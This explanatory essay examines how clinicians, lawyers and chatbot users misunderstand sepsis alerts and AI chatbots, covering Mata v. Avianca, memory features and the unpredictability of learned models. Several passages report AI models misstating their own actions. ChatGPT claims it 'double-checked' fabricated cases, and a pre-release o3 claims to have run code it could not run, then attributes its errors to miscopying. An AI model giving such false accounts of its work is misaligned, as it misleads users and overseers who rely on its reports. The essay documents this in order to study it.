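Sandhu and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, one of them a survey by Jennifer Ginestra and colleagues, which suggested that clinicians found sepsis alerts less useful when many of them were for stable patients. Clinicians who misread the alerts might respond this way, but so might clinicians who understood them and did not know what to do for a patient with no symptoms.

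Designers can avoid part of the problem by delaying an alert until the patient shows a sign of organ trouble. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) examines TREWS, a sepsis tool that did this at a 285-bed hospital. The delay shortens the warning, but it gives the doctor something to check at the bedside. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts that they evaluated.

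### From alert to antibiotics

At Saint Louis, the pop-up meant a risk of sepsis and was "not a diagnosis of sepsis", the hospital's director of clinical chemistry said. If the symptoms fitted, the clinician had to open an order set, a ready-made list of tests and treatments. Clinicians could also record that the symptoms didn't fit or that they needed to assess the patient further. But the hospital tracked how quickly staff responded, and the director said it needed to do more to get people to act on the order set. Staff could reasonably have concluded that the hospital expected them to treat the patient.

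Giving antibiotics on every alert would be a mistake, because on the 2021 figures about seven patients without sepsis would get them for each patient with it. Delaying antibiotics to examine the patient may also do little harm in doubtful cases. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* used two models to sort 34,087 patients by risk. About 40% fell into the "possible sepsis" group, where very few developed sepsis and antibiotic timing made little difference to outcomes.

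In Brisbane, hospital rules make a Q-ADDS alert an instruction for the nurse to assess the patient and, at higher scores, to notify a doctor or call an emergency team. The alert does not specify a treatment. A nurse educator there, talking about warnings for specific diagnoses, had seen colleagues become obsessed with the "fact" that a patient had sepsis when the cause was something unrelated.

Several nurses had also seen staff suspect that a patient was deteriorating but do nothing because the score was below the threshold. The interviews don't show whether those staff thought a low score meant the patient was safe, or knew it didn't but were reluctant to depart from the protocol.

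None of these studies traces an injury or death to a misread score. Kamran and colleagues mentioned unnecessary antibiotics and attention diverted from other patients as possible harms, but measured neither. Wong and colleagues did not study patient outcomes. In the 2021 validation, 60% of the patients with sepsis whom the Epic model failed to flag still received antibiotics in time. No evidence shows that the doctors treating the other 40% were waiting for an alert.

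The studies don't show how common misreading is, because none of them tested whether clinicians could correctly explain what a score meant. A short quiz on a single alert, covering how likely sepsis is, by when and by whose definition, would probably reveal more than another round of interviews.

### Is it enough to know how to respond?

Busy clinicians may need to know only what to do when an alert appears. Boeing used a similar argument to defend leaving MCAS out of the manual, saying that one procedure worked whatever the cause.

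The sepsis alert system TREWS provides the best support for the view that doctors can manage without knowing how a model works if the right response to an alert is always to go and look at the patient. Some of the 20 clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed used TREWS even though they wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed limits. It had actually learned patterns from past patients. One physician said that knowing it was a machine learning tool that does data mining "will be more than enough". Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of its alerts.

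But misunderstanding how TREWS calculated its result, as these clinicians did, is different from misunderstanding what the result refers to. Suppose two doctors examine a flagged patient, as instructed, and the patient looks well. The doctor who takes the alert for a diagnosis dismisses it, while the one who takes it for a forecast comes back in two hours. TREWS largely avoided this situation by waiting for signs of organ trouble, so its success is weak evidence about tools that alert earlier. Frequent use also doesn't show that clinicians made the right decisions.

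An instruction for responding to alerts also doesn't cover patients without an alert. In the Michigan validation, which used hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, two-thirds of the sepsis cases had no alert.

Whoever writes the instruction also needs to understand the score. A hospital that switched to the second version of Epic's sepsis model but kept the old threshold of 6 could flag too many patients. In the three hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, which had not tuned the model, that threshold would have flagged between a quarter and a half of all stays. At the threshold of 25 that Epic recommended for initial testing, 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis.

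The objection is mathematically correct, but it misinterprets the output. Doctors using the original Epic model at Michigan mostly needed to know that about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis or would develop it during that stay, and that two-thirds of patients who developed sepsis got no alert beforehand.

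## Search, checking and memory that a chatbot does not have

A chatbot can write "I double-checked this" without having checked anything. A user who believes this thinks the system did something that it did not do and may be unable to do, such as run a search, check an earlier answer, or recall a past conversation.

Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a search engine may expect the wrong kinds of errors, as well as too few of them. Search engines fail by returning old pages, irrelevant pages or nothing. A user who allows for those failures may still assume that a court case the chatbot describes in detail must exist, but a language model that writes without searching can invent one.

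### What happens with each feature on and off

A language model generates text from patterns it learned in training and from whatever text it receives with the request. Search, long-term memory and tools such as a calculator are part of the software around the model.

| Operation | With the feature on | With the feature off |
|---|---|---|
| looking something up | software sends a query to a search engine and passes text from the results to the model | the model writes from its training alone, sometimes with invented references |
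| checking an answer | the model runs code or opens a source, and gets the result back as new text | the model writes a second answer with the first one in view |
| remembering earlier conversations | software saves notes or searches old chats, and adds what it finds to the new request | the model receives only the current conversation |

The right-hand column is sometimes useful. A second answer can correct an arithmetic mistake or a contradiction, because the text already contains everything needed to spot the error, but it can't establish whether a court case exists without outside information. A chatbot with its memory feature off can still refer to earlier messages in the same conversation, because the software sends them along with each new one. In a very long conversation, the oldest messages may no longer fit.

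In early 2023 it was broadly right to tell people that ChatGPT could not search the web. Many chatbots now can, but whether they search for a given message may depend on the settings, the subscription, the employer's restrictions and the wording of the question. The same chat window therefore has modes. Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot at home for a tax threshold, and it searches and finds the current one. The next day she asks a similar question at work, where her employer has turned web search off, and gets last year's figure in the same confident style. Her belief that the chatbot looks things up, which was true at home, is now false. She has confused two modes if she knows that search can be off, but if she has never heard of the setting, she is wrong about what the system can do.

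### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case of a person mistakenly believing that a chatbot could search arose from an injury claim against the airline Avianca. According to the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023), Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, and Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents to oppose the dismissal.

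Schwartz had practised in New York for 30 years and had never used ChatGPT professionally, according to a news report hosted by Washington Courts. His firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main legal databases, and its subscription to a smaller one gave limited access to federal cases. He testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine", according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

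The version of ChatGPT that Schwartz used had no search function. It generated at least six fake court decisions, with quotations, and Mata's lawyers cited them. Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They submitted what looked like excerpts from the opinions, but ChatGPT had produced those excerpts too.

Schwartz had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real and whether the others were fake. In the chat records he later filed, ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis. One reply presented this as the result of "double-checking". He also looked for *Varghese* elsewhere and found nothing. According to an Inner City Press reporter's notes from the hearing, he explained that he thought some cases could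 not be found on Google.

That explanation shows how his belief led him to discount evidence against it. If ChatGPT covers more cases than other databases, it should find some that they lack, so failing to find a case elsewhere hardly counts against it. Searching elsewhere therefore seemed uninformative to him, although it was the only informative check he made.

Castel did not accept this as an excuse. He found that Schwartz and the colleague who had signed the filing acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court, and he fined them and their firm $5,000. Legal Dive reports that he also found Schwartz's claim that ChatGPT only supplemented his research to be untrue. The belief that ChatGPT was searching for cases explains the first filing fairly well, but it explains much less of what the lawyers did after their opponents reported that the cases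 could not be found.

### How many invented citations come from this belief?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly fake citations. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database omits fakes that nobody noticed, because it covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

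The numbers have been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives evidence against part of this explanation. Across eight generations of ChatGPT models, the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Both could be right, because if chatbots now search more often before answering, fewer fakes will reach the courts even if the model alone is no better at recalling cases. GPT-5.1 also dates from November 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about this year's models.

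Nobody has counted how many of these filers believed that the chatbot had looked the cases up. The best evidence is what lawyers told the courts afterwards. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects explanations from court records. The lawyers most often blamed an assistant, while others blamed haste, illness or an internet outage. A few described a false belief, including a New York lawyer who claimed not to have known that such tools could fabricate cases.

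A Louisiana lawyer's account comes closest to mode confusion. She told the court that she had verified her citations in Westlaw Precision, which she now understood to include AI-assisted research, and not in Westlaw's standalone database. She thought she was comparing the citations with a record of real cases.

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and concluded that in "many" of them the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can be wrong, but gave no number. That mistake is also broader than believing that a chatbot searches for cases. A lawyer might know that ChatGPT writes from its training and still think it recalls case law very well. Some of the lawyers who blamed an assistant did not know anyone had used a chatbot, so they had no belief about it.

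Lawyers also have a reason to plead ignorance, because it sounds better than admitting carelessness, but the plea has become less believable. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early cases repeatedly claimed that they didn't know AI could fabricate, or that they thought it was equivalent to a database such as Westlaw, but since 2024 professional guidance has told them to understand these tools before using them. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 14 US entries involving lawyers in 2024 and 361 in 2026 up to October. More lawyers were using AI, so the growth doesn't prove that they knew the risk. Still, carelessness probably explains a larger share of the lawyers' cases now than it did in 2023.

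In Vaquill's count, however, 885 of the 1,492 US entries (59%) involved people representing themselves rather than lawyers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) cites courts' observations that such people often don't know AI can invent cases and lack access to commercial legal databases. They are more plausible candidates than lawyers for having thought the chatbot was searching for cases, but this is still a guess. Courts could test it by asking every filer where they thought the chatbot got the case.

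### Asking a chatbot whether it wrote an essay

In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce told a class that he had pasted their essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. Rolling Stone reported that he had tested each essay twice, and that ChatGPT had answered that it wrote essays the students had submitted. He told the students they would receive an "X", which the university later described as a temporary mark for incomplete work. Some students protested and sent timestamped drafts to show that they had written the essays.

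To answer his question, ChatGPT would have needed either a searchable record of what it had written for other users or a reliable way to recognise its own style. It had neither, and simply generated a likely reply to the essay and the question. Asking twice shows at most that the same question tends to get the same answer, even though it looks like a careful repetition of the test. When readers on Reddit pasted in part of the instructor's own doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT replied that a program like itself could have generated it.

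The university said that nobody had failed or missed graduation because of the episode. It cleared several students, and one admitted using ChatGPT in the course. That admission doesn't show that the method worked, because a test that flags almost everything will also flag the work of students who cheated.

### Why the chatbot's own account is weak evidence

Schwartz and the instructor both asked the chatbot what it had done, which seems natural because a person who has looked something up can usually say where. But a chatbot generates its account of an operation the same way it generates the rest of its text. If the software has given the model a record of the search, the account may be accurate. Without one, the model can still produce a fluent description of a search, because its training text contains many such descriptions.

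Models also describe actions that never took place. In April 2025 the research nonprofit Transluce reported on its tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some, in one case on a laptop "outside of ChatGPT". When users pointed out that a result was wrong, it sometimes attributed the error to miscopying the number. Transluce suggested that one cause was that the model no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns. If so, it lacked the information it needed to tell users how it had reached an earlier answer.

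Newer chatbots can often run code, so the same claim may now be true. This makes it harder to judge, because the user can't dismiss it as impossible.

A chatbot may invent sources even when a user asks for them repeatedly. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots of their choice for their own work. One asked ChatGPT for sources three times. It returned invented references in proper academic format and repeated the same two links, which were only partly relevant. Neither of the two participants who used Google's Gemini tried its built-in function for double-checking an answer.

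### Interfaces that show real searches

A better way to check whether a chatbot ran a search is to look at the record the software makes when it runs one, such as a list of the queries it sent and the pages it opened. The model does not write this record, so it can't invent an entry. Users may still not understand the record.

Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, built four chat interfaces that ran real web searches. The first showed only the answer. The second added links to sources, the third also showed the search query, and the fourth added a yes-or-no label showing whether the answer was in the source documents. Sixteen people who regularly used chatbots to search tried all four in that order.

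Participants liked the links and often opened them, but did not take them as a strong sign that the chatbot had searched the web. Some had seen chatbots produce fake links or add sources after writing the answer. Three participants who already understood more about these systems inferred that it had searched, and two worked it out from seeing the query and the links together. Others used the displayed query to run the search themselves, which is a good way to check an answer whatever one believes about the chatbot.

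Most participants could describe the technology in general but could not explain a particular answer. One had heard that the chatbot calculates the probability of the next word, but then described it as finding resources in a "database". The participants came from the researchers' own network, and nearly all of those who gave details had a master's degree, so the general public would probably do no better.

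A genuine search record also doesn't prove that the answer matches the pages. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still produced false material 17% to 33% of the time. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, and that the reference apparently came from an AI response during an internet search (quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, 2026). A lawyer's only mistake in that position may be to think that a real search had found the case.

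### Who checks the answers

Users have to check a chatbot's answer themselves if the chatbot may not have checked it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. The chatbot could search the web and gave links. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

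Most participants were consistent across the six questions, with 82 consulting non-AI websites for all of them and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to consult these sites when the chatbot was wrong, and those who trusted chatbots more consulted them less often. Only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened were ones the chatbot had linked to.

Half of the participants used a warm-styled chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The researchers kept the content of the answers the same regardless of style. When the answer was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it, after adjusting for other factors. Across right and wrong answers together, the effect was too uncertain to count as established.

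Checking answers on ordinary websites did not make participants more accurate. However, checking was harder than usual because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results conflict and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading results. A made-up court case is much easier to expose, since a search of court records will not find it. The study also measured how much people relied on a chatbot that could search, and did not ask participants what they thought it had done.

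Checking one answer can also discourage people from checking the next. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed an academic who looked up a quotation, found its parts in the original paper, and then accepted the next two quotations without checking them. Six participants in the study put off checking until they needed the material for their work. This saves them from checking ideas they will drop, but they have to remember later which claims they never checked.

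### What people think a chatbot remembers

Users can wrongly assume that a chatbot will remember something, or that it won't. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy while the chatbot's memory feature is off, and the chatbot replies that it will keep this in mind. A week later, the user starts a new conversation and asks for a cake recipe without mentioning the allergy. The chatbot's reply was true only for the first conversation, so the recipe may contain almonds.

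The opposite mistake is to assume that the chatbot has kept nothing. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without an explicit instruction from the user. CJR also reports that chatbots have sometimes brought up memories that users had deleted, so a confirmation that something is gone still needs checking in a later conversation.

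Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 people about ChatGPT's memory feature, which they all used. They saw its memory as detailed, accurate and permanent, unlike a person's. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it had stored about them. The interviews show that people can use the feature without knowing what it contains, though 20 are too few to show how common these beliefs are.

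Even one of the regular chatbot users in Degachi's study assumed that the chatbot was looking up all their other chats, yet started new ones so that it would "think from a fresh perspective". A new chat gives a fresh start if memory is off, but with memory on, the chatbot may bring back material that the user wanted to leave behind.

How chatbots are described can also affect which abilities people attribute to them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Participants then rated how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings for thinking abilities, which included remembering things, averaged 5.00 among those who saw the companion video and 4.47 among everyone else.

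The companion video did not increase trust in the models' output. Its viewers rated their trust at 4.31, compared with 4.77 among people who had seen the tool video. So a video can lead people to credit a chatbot with more abilities without making them rely on it more. In a second study of 604 people, the companion video again led its viewers to attribute more capacities to chatbots, while the machine video made its viewers less likely to accept self-contradictory answers.

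These ratings of "remembering things" don't show whether anyone was mistaken about memory, because the survey did not specify whether the chatbot had saved notes. Without them, a chatbot can remember only the current conversation.

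## Why learned components are harder to predict

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules someone wrote. Chatbots and sepsis scores depend on learned components, whereas MCAS and the MD-88's altitude capture followed written rules. Operators misunderstood all of these, so the claim that learned components are harder to predict needs an argument. One version has four premises:

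1. A mental model has to be much simpler than the system it describes, or nobody could learn and use it.
2. A simple mental model predicts a system well if the system's behaviour follows a few rules.
3. The successes and errors of a learned component often follow no rule that a person would guess.
4. People who lack a rule generalise from a few experiences, or from how a person would behave.

If all four claims are true, people's mental models of learned components will often mislead them. Few dispute the need for simplicity, but there is disagreement about whether learned components follow rules that people could pick up, and about how badly people do without such rules.

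### A list of modes and a trained network

Rushby could search every sequence of inputs to the MD-88's autopilot because he could list its modes. Within a mode, the autopilot responds continuously, so the aircraft climbs a little faster if the pilot turns the wheel a little further. But one rule covers all of these responses, and the pilot mainly has to know when a different rule applies.

A trained network calculates its output from the whole input, using millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody chose those numbers individually, and no list shows which inputs change the network's behaviour. A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. If a model is asked where prices are heading and gives "rise" a 51% chance of being the next word and "fall" 49%, an extra phrase in the question could reverse the order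 and lead the model to explain why prices will fall.

### Wording and chance

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) describes how an earlier chatbot that could add 50-digit numbers might get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, then get it right when the user typed "3913 + 92 =".

Newer models are less sensitive to wording, but the problem remains. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested 46 models on 541 instructions, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. They then tested the models on sets of ten close variants, which rephrased the instruction, added a harmless requirement or changed a detail such as the word count. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original instructions but got all ten variants right in only about 78% of the sets.

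GPT-5's failures must cluster on certain instructions, because if it had failed at random on 4.1% of prompts, it would have got all ten right only 66% of the time. A user who knew which instructions caused failures could avoid them, but those instructions are hard to identify. Dong and colleagues found that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fail.

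Irrelevant context can reduce a model's accuracy more than changes in wording can. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. The passage, typically about 37 words long, lowered average accuracy from 59% to 46%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason before answering lost about as much accuracy as the others. Irrelevant details distract people too, but someone who knows a colleague well may have some idea which details will distract that colleague.

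Answers can also change when the question stays the same, because chatbots normally choose at random among likely next words. Akimitsu set this randomness to zero and asked each question five times. The answer still changed about twice for every three sets of five answers.

How much this matters to an operator depends on the kind of error. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard formula to separate two kinds:

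error = bias² + variance

Users can learn to expect a model's error when it picks the same wrong option every time (bias), but they can't predict what it will do in a particular case when its choice changes between runs (variance). For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took longer reasoning. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, variance's share stayed level or grew with model size, although that trend was noisy.

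One successful trial can give a misleading impression. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* tested twelve models as automated assessment tools, running each three times. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run. A teacher who tried one of these models only once could have concluded that it was among the best.

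### Tasks that look alike

People expect similar tasks to be about equally hard, but a learned component may do well on one and fail on another. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 trick questions meant to be very easy for people. Ten questions were answered correctly by all eight models every time, and three were never answered correctly by any of them. One category, about actions that defeat their own purpose, included questions from both groups. Each category had only five questions, and the researchers did not test how easy people found them.

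*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a theory of why users meet more failures than an average suggests. In this theory, a model is like a bridge with supports at the tasks it handles well, and spans between them that sag more the longer they are. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer ones, so a better model can be just as uneven as the old one.

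Gans assumes that the supports fall at random and that users' tasks are spread evenly. Developers presumably work hardest on the most common tasks, which would put more supports near those tasks. Users with common requests would then meet fewer failures than the theory predicts, and users with unusual ones might meet more.

Some errors do follow a pattern people can describe. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-maximum accuracy, with no detectable difference between the two languages tested. The errors were concentrated in questions that required updating probabilities or involved science that was still changing, a pattern a genetics teacher could remember. This was only a multiple-choice test in one subject, but it shows that "no rule a person would guess" is too strong to describe learned components in general.

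### Retraining and models that differ between hospitals

Retraining can change behaviour that the developer did not intend to change. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training that made them warmer. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 points on trivia. A user who noticed only the friendlier tone would have no reason to check the model's medical answers more carefully. The production-line experiments on updates showed that even a more accurate version can make a team perform worse if it introduces errors where people have learned to trust it.

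A medical prediction model can also continue learning after a hospital installs it. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, call such models "adaptive" and models that stay fixed "locked". An adaptive model changes as it learns, and copies at different hospitals become less alike because they learn from different patients and record-keeping. The same patient's data could eventually produce different scores at two hospitals, or at one hospital in March and in June.

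Hatherley and Sparrow accept that clinicians already cope with equipment and treatments that vary and change, but worry that adaptive models may change faster than clinicians can adjust. Hospitals could keep their copies of a model alike by training them jointly, without pooling patient records. However, a single shared model may not suit any hospital's patients particularly well, so the more predictable model could be less accurate.

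When the argument was made, regulators had approved only locked systems, so it was a forecast, not a report of harm. But some of the same variation already exists, since hospitals that tuned Epic's sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds.

Driver assistance raises a similar problem if one network, trained end to end on recorded driving, turns camera images into steering and braking. An owner's manual can include the rule for whether turning the wheel cancels the steering support, because engineers wrote that rule, but it cannot include a comparable rule for how the network will respond to a cyclist half hidden by a van. A driver who understands every mode could therefore still be wrong about what the car will do. If the manufacturer updates the network overnight, the car may also start responding differently to such a cyclist, even though the dashboard shows the same symbols.

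### Learning where a system fails

People can learn a system's weak spots from experience if those weak spots are simple and consistent. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with the production-line game from the update experiments. Workers recruited online earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice from an AI system called Marvin and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. Rejecting the advice and having the answer computed earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right.

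The researchers chose the conditions under which Marvin gave workers wrong advice. In one version it was wrong about every small circle, and one worker took about 45 rounds to work this out. The worker first learned to reject Marvin's advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that the colour didn't matter. Workers scored lower when two separate combinations of features caused errors instead of one, and generally lower when the objects had more features. This supports the premise that a usable mental model has to be simple.

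The researchers also made the rule less reliable. The table adds the average value of accepting Marvin's advice, worked out from the payments.

| Marvin's error rate where the rule applies | Marvin's error rate elsewhere | Average value of accepting where the rule applies | Average value of accepting elsewhere | Did workers learn when to accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | yes |
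| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | yes |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | yes, but they trusted Marvin less |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | barely; the share choosing well stayed near 50% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that people struggle to learn a rule for when a system fails if it can also fail in other cases. The payments may also explain the last result. Even a worker who had found the rule would gain only a cent on average by accepting Marvin's advice when the rule didn't predict a failure, while risking 16 cents, so giving up on Marvin cost little.

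Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may make people look better at learning the rule than they are. Seven years later, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still says that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so the result has limited support.

People can plan around a rule that makes no sense, as long as it is consistent. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers planted odd faults in the AI players. One AI player stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant while it had an odd number of marines. Nobody would have guessed that rule from how people play, but participants who understood it could lure the enemies out of that quadrant.

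### Judging a machine by human standards

Someone who sees a colleague solve a hard equation will reasonably assume the colleague can add. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about language models. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

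For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change anyone's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. People did generalise between questions that seemed related, and this sometimes misled them. After Llama-2, a 2023 model, correctly tracked which positions three football players held after swapping places, people became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

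The researchers then compared people's predicted expectations with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best when both kinds of misjudgement counted equally. It came last when the scoring represented a very cautious user, who relies on a model only if at least 99% sure of its answer. But it scored 0.379, only slightly below the 0.392 of Alpaca, a much weaker model. With that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. The scores imply that people gave either model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The study is therefore good evidence that people fail to foresee errors, but weak evidence that they are worse at foreseeing a better model's errors.

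In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested the analogy to people more directly, using 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its accuracy was not correlated with how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. As difficulty rose, the accuracy they expected fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a human solver, so they treated ChatGPT as only partly like a person.

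The analogy can also make people too sceptical. The same researchers showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some answers misunderstood the question as a person might, and others as no sensible person would. Parents rated the two kinds as equally useless, but 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more humanlike ones. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found a similar but smaller effect. Ratings fell by about 30 points when the system missed someone barely visible near the tracks, and by about 12 more when the person was easy to see.

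People may also project their own preferences onto a model. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

These experiments used either models that companies have since replaced or hypothetical ones. People probably still judge machines by human standards, but the resulting mistakes may be much larger or smaller now.

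### Pilots did not understand their autopilots either

Written rules don't guarantee an accurate mental model. Many of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study misunderstood the autothrottle, and the three on Asiana 214 misunderstood HOLD mode. The studies of learned components compare these components with one another or with people, so they don't show that operators predict a chatbot less accurately than pilots predict an autopilot.

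This objection shows that rule-based automation can be hard to predict, but its surprises are easier to explain afterward. Once investigators understood HOLD, they could state the exception in a sentence, and an airline could teach it to every 777 pilot. A developer who investigates a chatbot's wrong answer may not find an exception that can be stated so simply. Retraining may fix that answer without showing which similar questions the chatbot still gets wrong.

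### Predicting animals and colleagues

Users probably don't need to understand a chatbot's network to predict its behaviour, just as a rider can predict a horse without knowing any neuroscience. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* argues that understanding the technology is not enough, and that people also need to analyse how the system behaves. Players who won more often had better estimates of the AI player's abilities, though understanding the AI may have helped them win, or winning may have helped them understand it.

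Learning from behaviour works well with a horse because the rider deals with the same horse every day and sees at once when a prediction fails. Some learned components can also meet these conditions. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI system, and saw the result each time. The best policy was to use the AI system only for problems that people found hard. When the AI system had a name and a human-like manner, 55% of participants ended up with that policy and 34% used the AI system for every problem. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% ended up with the best policy and 15% used the AI system for every problem.

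So experience does not always mislead people. These participants had two labelled types of problem, immediate feedback and a system that stayed the same. A lawyer who learns of a wrong date months later, after two system updates, has none of these advantages.

### Fewer errors in stranger places

As language models improved, there was often still no range of easy questions in which a user could safely stop checking for errors. Zhou and colleagues found that models up to GPT-4 did worse on questions people consider harder, which helps users somewhat, but still made mistakes on very easy ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

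Some of language models' apparent errors on easy questions are due to mistakes in the tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected wrong labels and ambiguous questions in widely used tests, and these flaws accounted for most of the models' apparent errors on many of the tests. Almost every leading model of the time still made real mistakes on almost every corrected test.

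Rarer but stranger errors can leave people better or worse off, depending on how they respond. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 answers and its user catches 6, so 4 get through. A more accurate model makes only 5 errors, but they look so plausible that the user catches none, and all 5 get through. If it made only 3, fewer errors would get through even if the user caught none. A large enough drop in errors can therefore make up for the user catching fewer of them, but a lower error rate alone doesn't show that it has.

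### Models that state their own uncertainty

A user wouldn't need to predict errors if the system could flag them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well language models' internal probabilities distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and how much of that information reaches users. In the experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct. On the AUROC scale used for the sepsis models, where 0.5 is guessing, the language models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60.

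Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording that matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure", narrowed the gap, but it did not lead participants to choose more correct answers themselves. Most lacked expertise in the subjects, and knowing that an answer was doubtful did not give them a better one.

The internal signal is also a limited guide to a model's errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing how often a model is wrong from knowing which answers are wrong. A model can be right on 75% of the answers to which it assigns 75% confidence, but that confidence doesn't show which quarter are wrong. In one practical example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding more than half of the correct answers. Out of 100 answers, that would leave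 at most 37 correct and about 2 wrong.

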